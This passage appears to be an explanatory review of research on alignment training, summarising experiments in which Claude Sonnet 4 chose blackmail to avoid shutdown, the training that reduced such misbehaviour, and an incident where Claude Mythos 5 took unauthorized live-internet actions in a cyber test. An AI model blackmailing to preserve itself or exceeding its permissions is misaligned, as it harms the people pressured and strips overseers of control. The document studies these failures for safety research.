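*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model. The tests put the model in a fictional company and gave it an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. One model in these tests called blackmail an ethical gray area, then chose it because its assigned goal came first. The table shows how often Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of training, averaged over three such tests.

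| Training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of that kind | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

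The first two rows show that examples in which the AI always did the right thing reduced the model's misbehavior by only about a third. Examples that also included the reasons worked much better.

The last row is the best evidence in this literature that judging can lead to acting. The model was trained on conversations in which it advised a person facing a dilemma. During this training it never had to resist temptation itself and used no tools, but its conduct improved as much as it did after 28 times as much direct practice. The advice training also produced the best results on a broader audit of the model's behavior, on which direct practice had made little difference.

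The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Before training, Kutasov and colleagues had a model rewrite each answer to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time, hardly less than with no training. To improve a model's conduct, the advice it is trained to give therefore has to be good, and someone has to know what good advice looks like.

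Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. With a large enough collection, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. Across these experimental models, those whose answers to open questions about values were closer to the constitution also blackmailed less. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, and a gap of this kind persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. A model can evidently learn a set of values as facts about a character without fully adopting them.

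In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) separated learning about values from practicing them. They first trained models on documents explaining a specification, a description of how the model should behave and why, and then on short conversations that follow it. Together, the two steps cut misbehavior in tests like Kutasov's from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither step alone reduced it nearly as much. Learning what the specification asks for was not enough to produce good conduct, but it made practice far more effective, and one of the models needed only about one-fortieth as many examples to reach the same result. The advantage can shrink with enough practice. In one model, training on conversations that included written reasoning eventually worked as well without the documents.

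Li and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that shows why practice alone can mislead. They trained two copies of a model on identical statements about cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these tastes to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions. The two copies had learned different values from the same approved behavior, which is the danger Soares and Samin warn of.

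The effects of training on rewards can carry over to other tasks too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual training with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. Compared with a model that had only the usual training, the new model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3. Another version, whose added conversations were all about health, still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating on code.

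These gains are broad, but they don't show that good conduct is a single trait. When Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI's models on many such tests, a model's rank on one test was only weakly related to its rank on another (an average correlation of 0.107). A developer who sees a model behave well in one setting therefore learns rather little about how it will behave in another.

In Chen and colleagues' study, the agents' best methods also worked on tests held back during training, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Chen and colleagues chose ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, and training may carry over less well for faults that nobody yet knows how to test for.

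Lindsey is more pessimistic about alignment training in practice. He writes that it often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. His view is compatible with the experimental results, which come from the methods that worked best on tests the researchers could run. Kutasov and colleagues describe the same kind of failure in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. After direct practice on similar dilemmas, it almost never blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

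Anthropic has used the newer methods in every model it has released since Opus 4.5, according to Kutasov and colleagues. Claude Mythos 5 came out later and presumably had similar training, but it took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test that AISI ran with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this and three other incidents partly to poor security, partly to a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and partly to motivated reasoning. Motivated reasoning is a failure of judgment as well as of conduct, because a model that concludes through it that a forbidden step is acceptable has judged wrongly, even if it would have answered the same question well when it had no task to finish.
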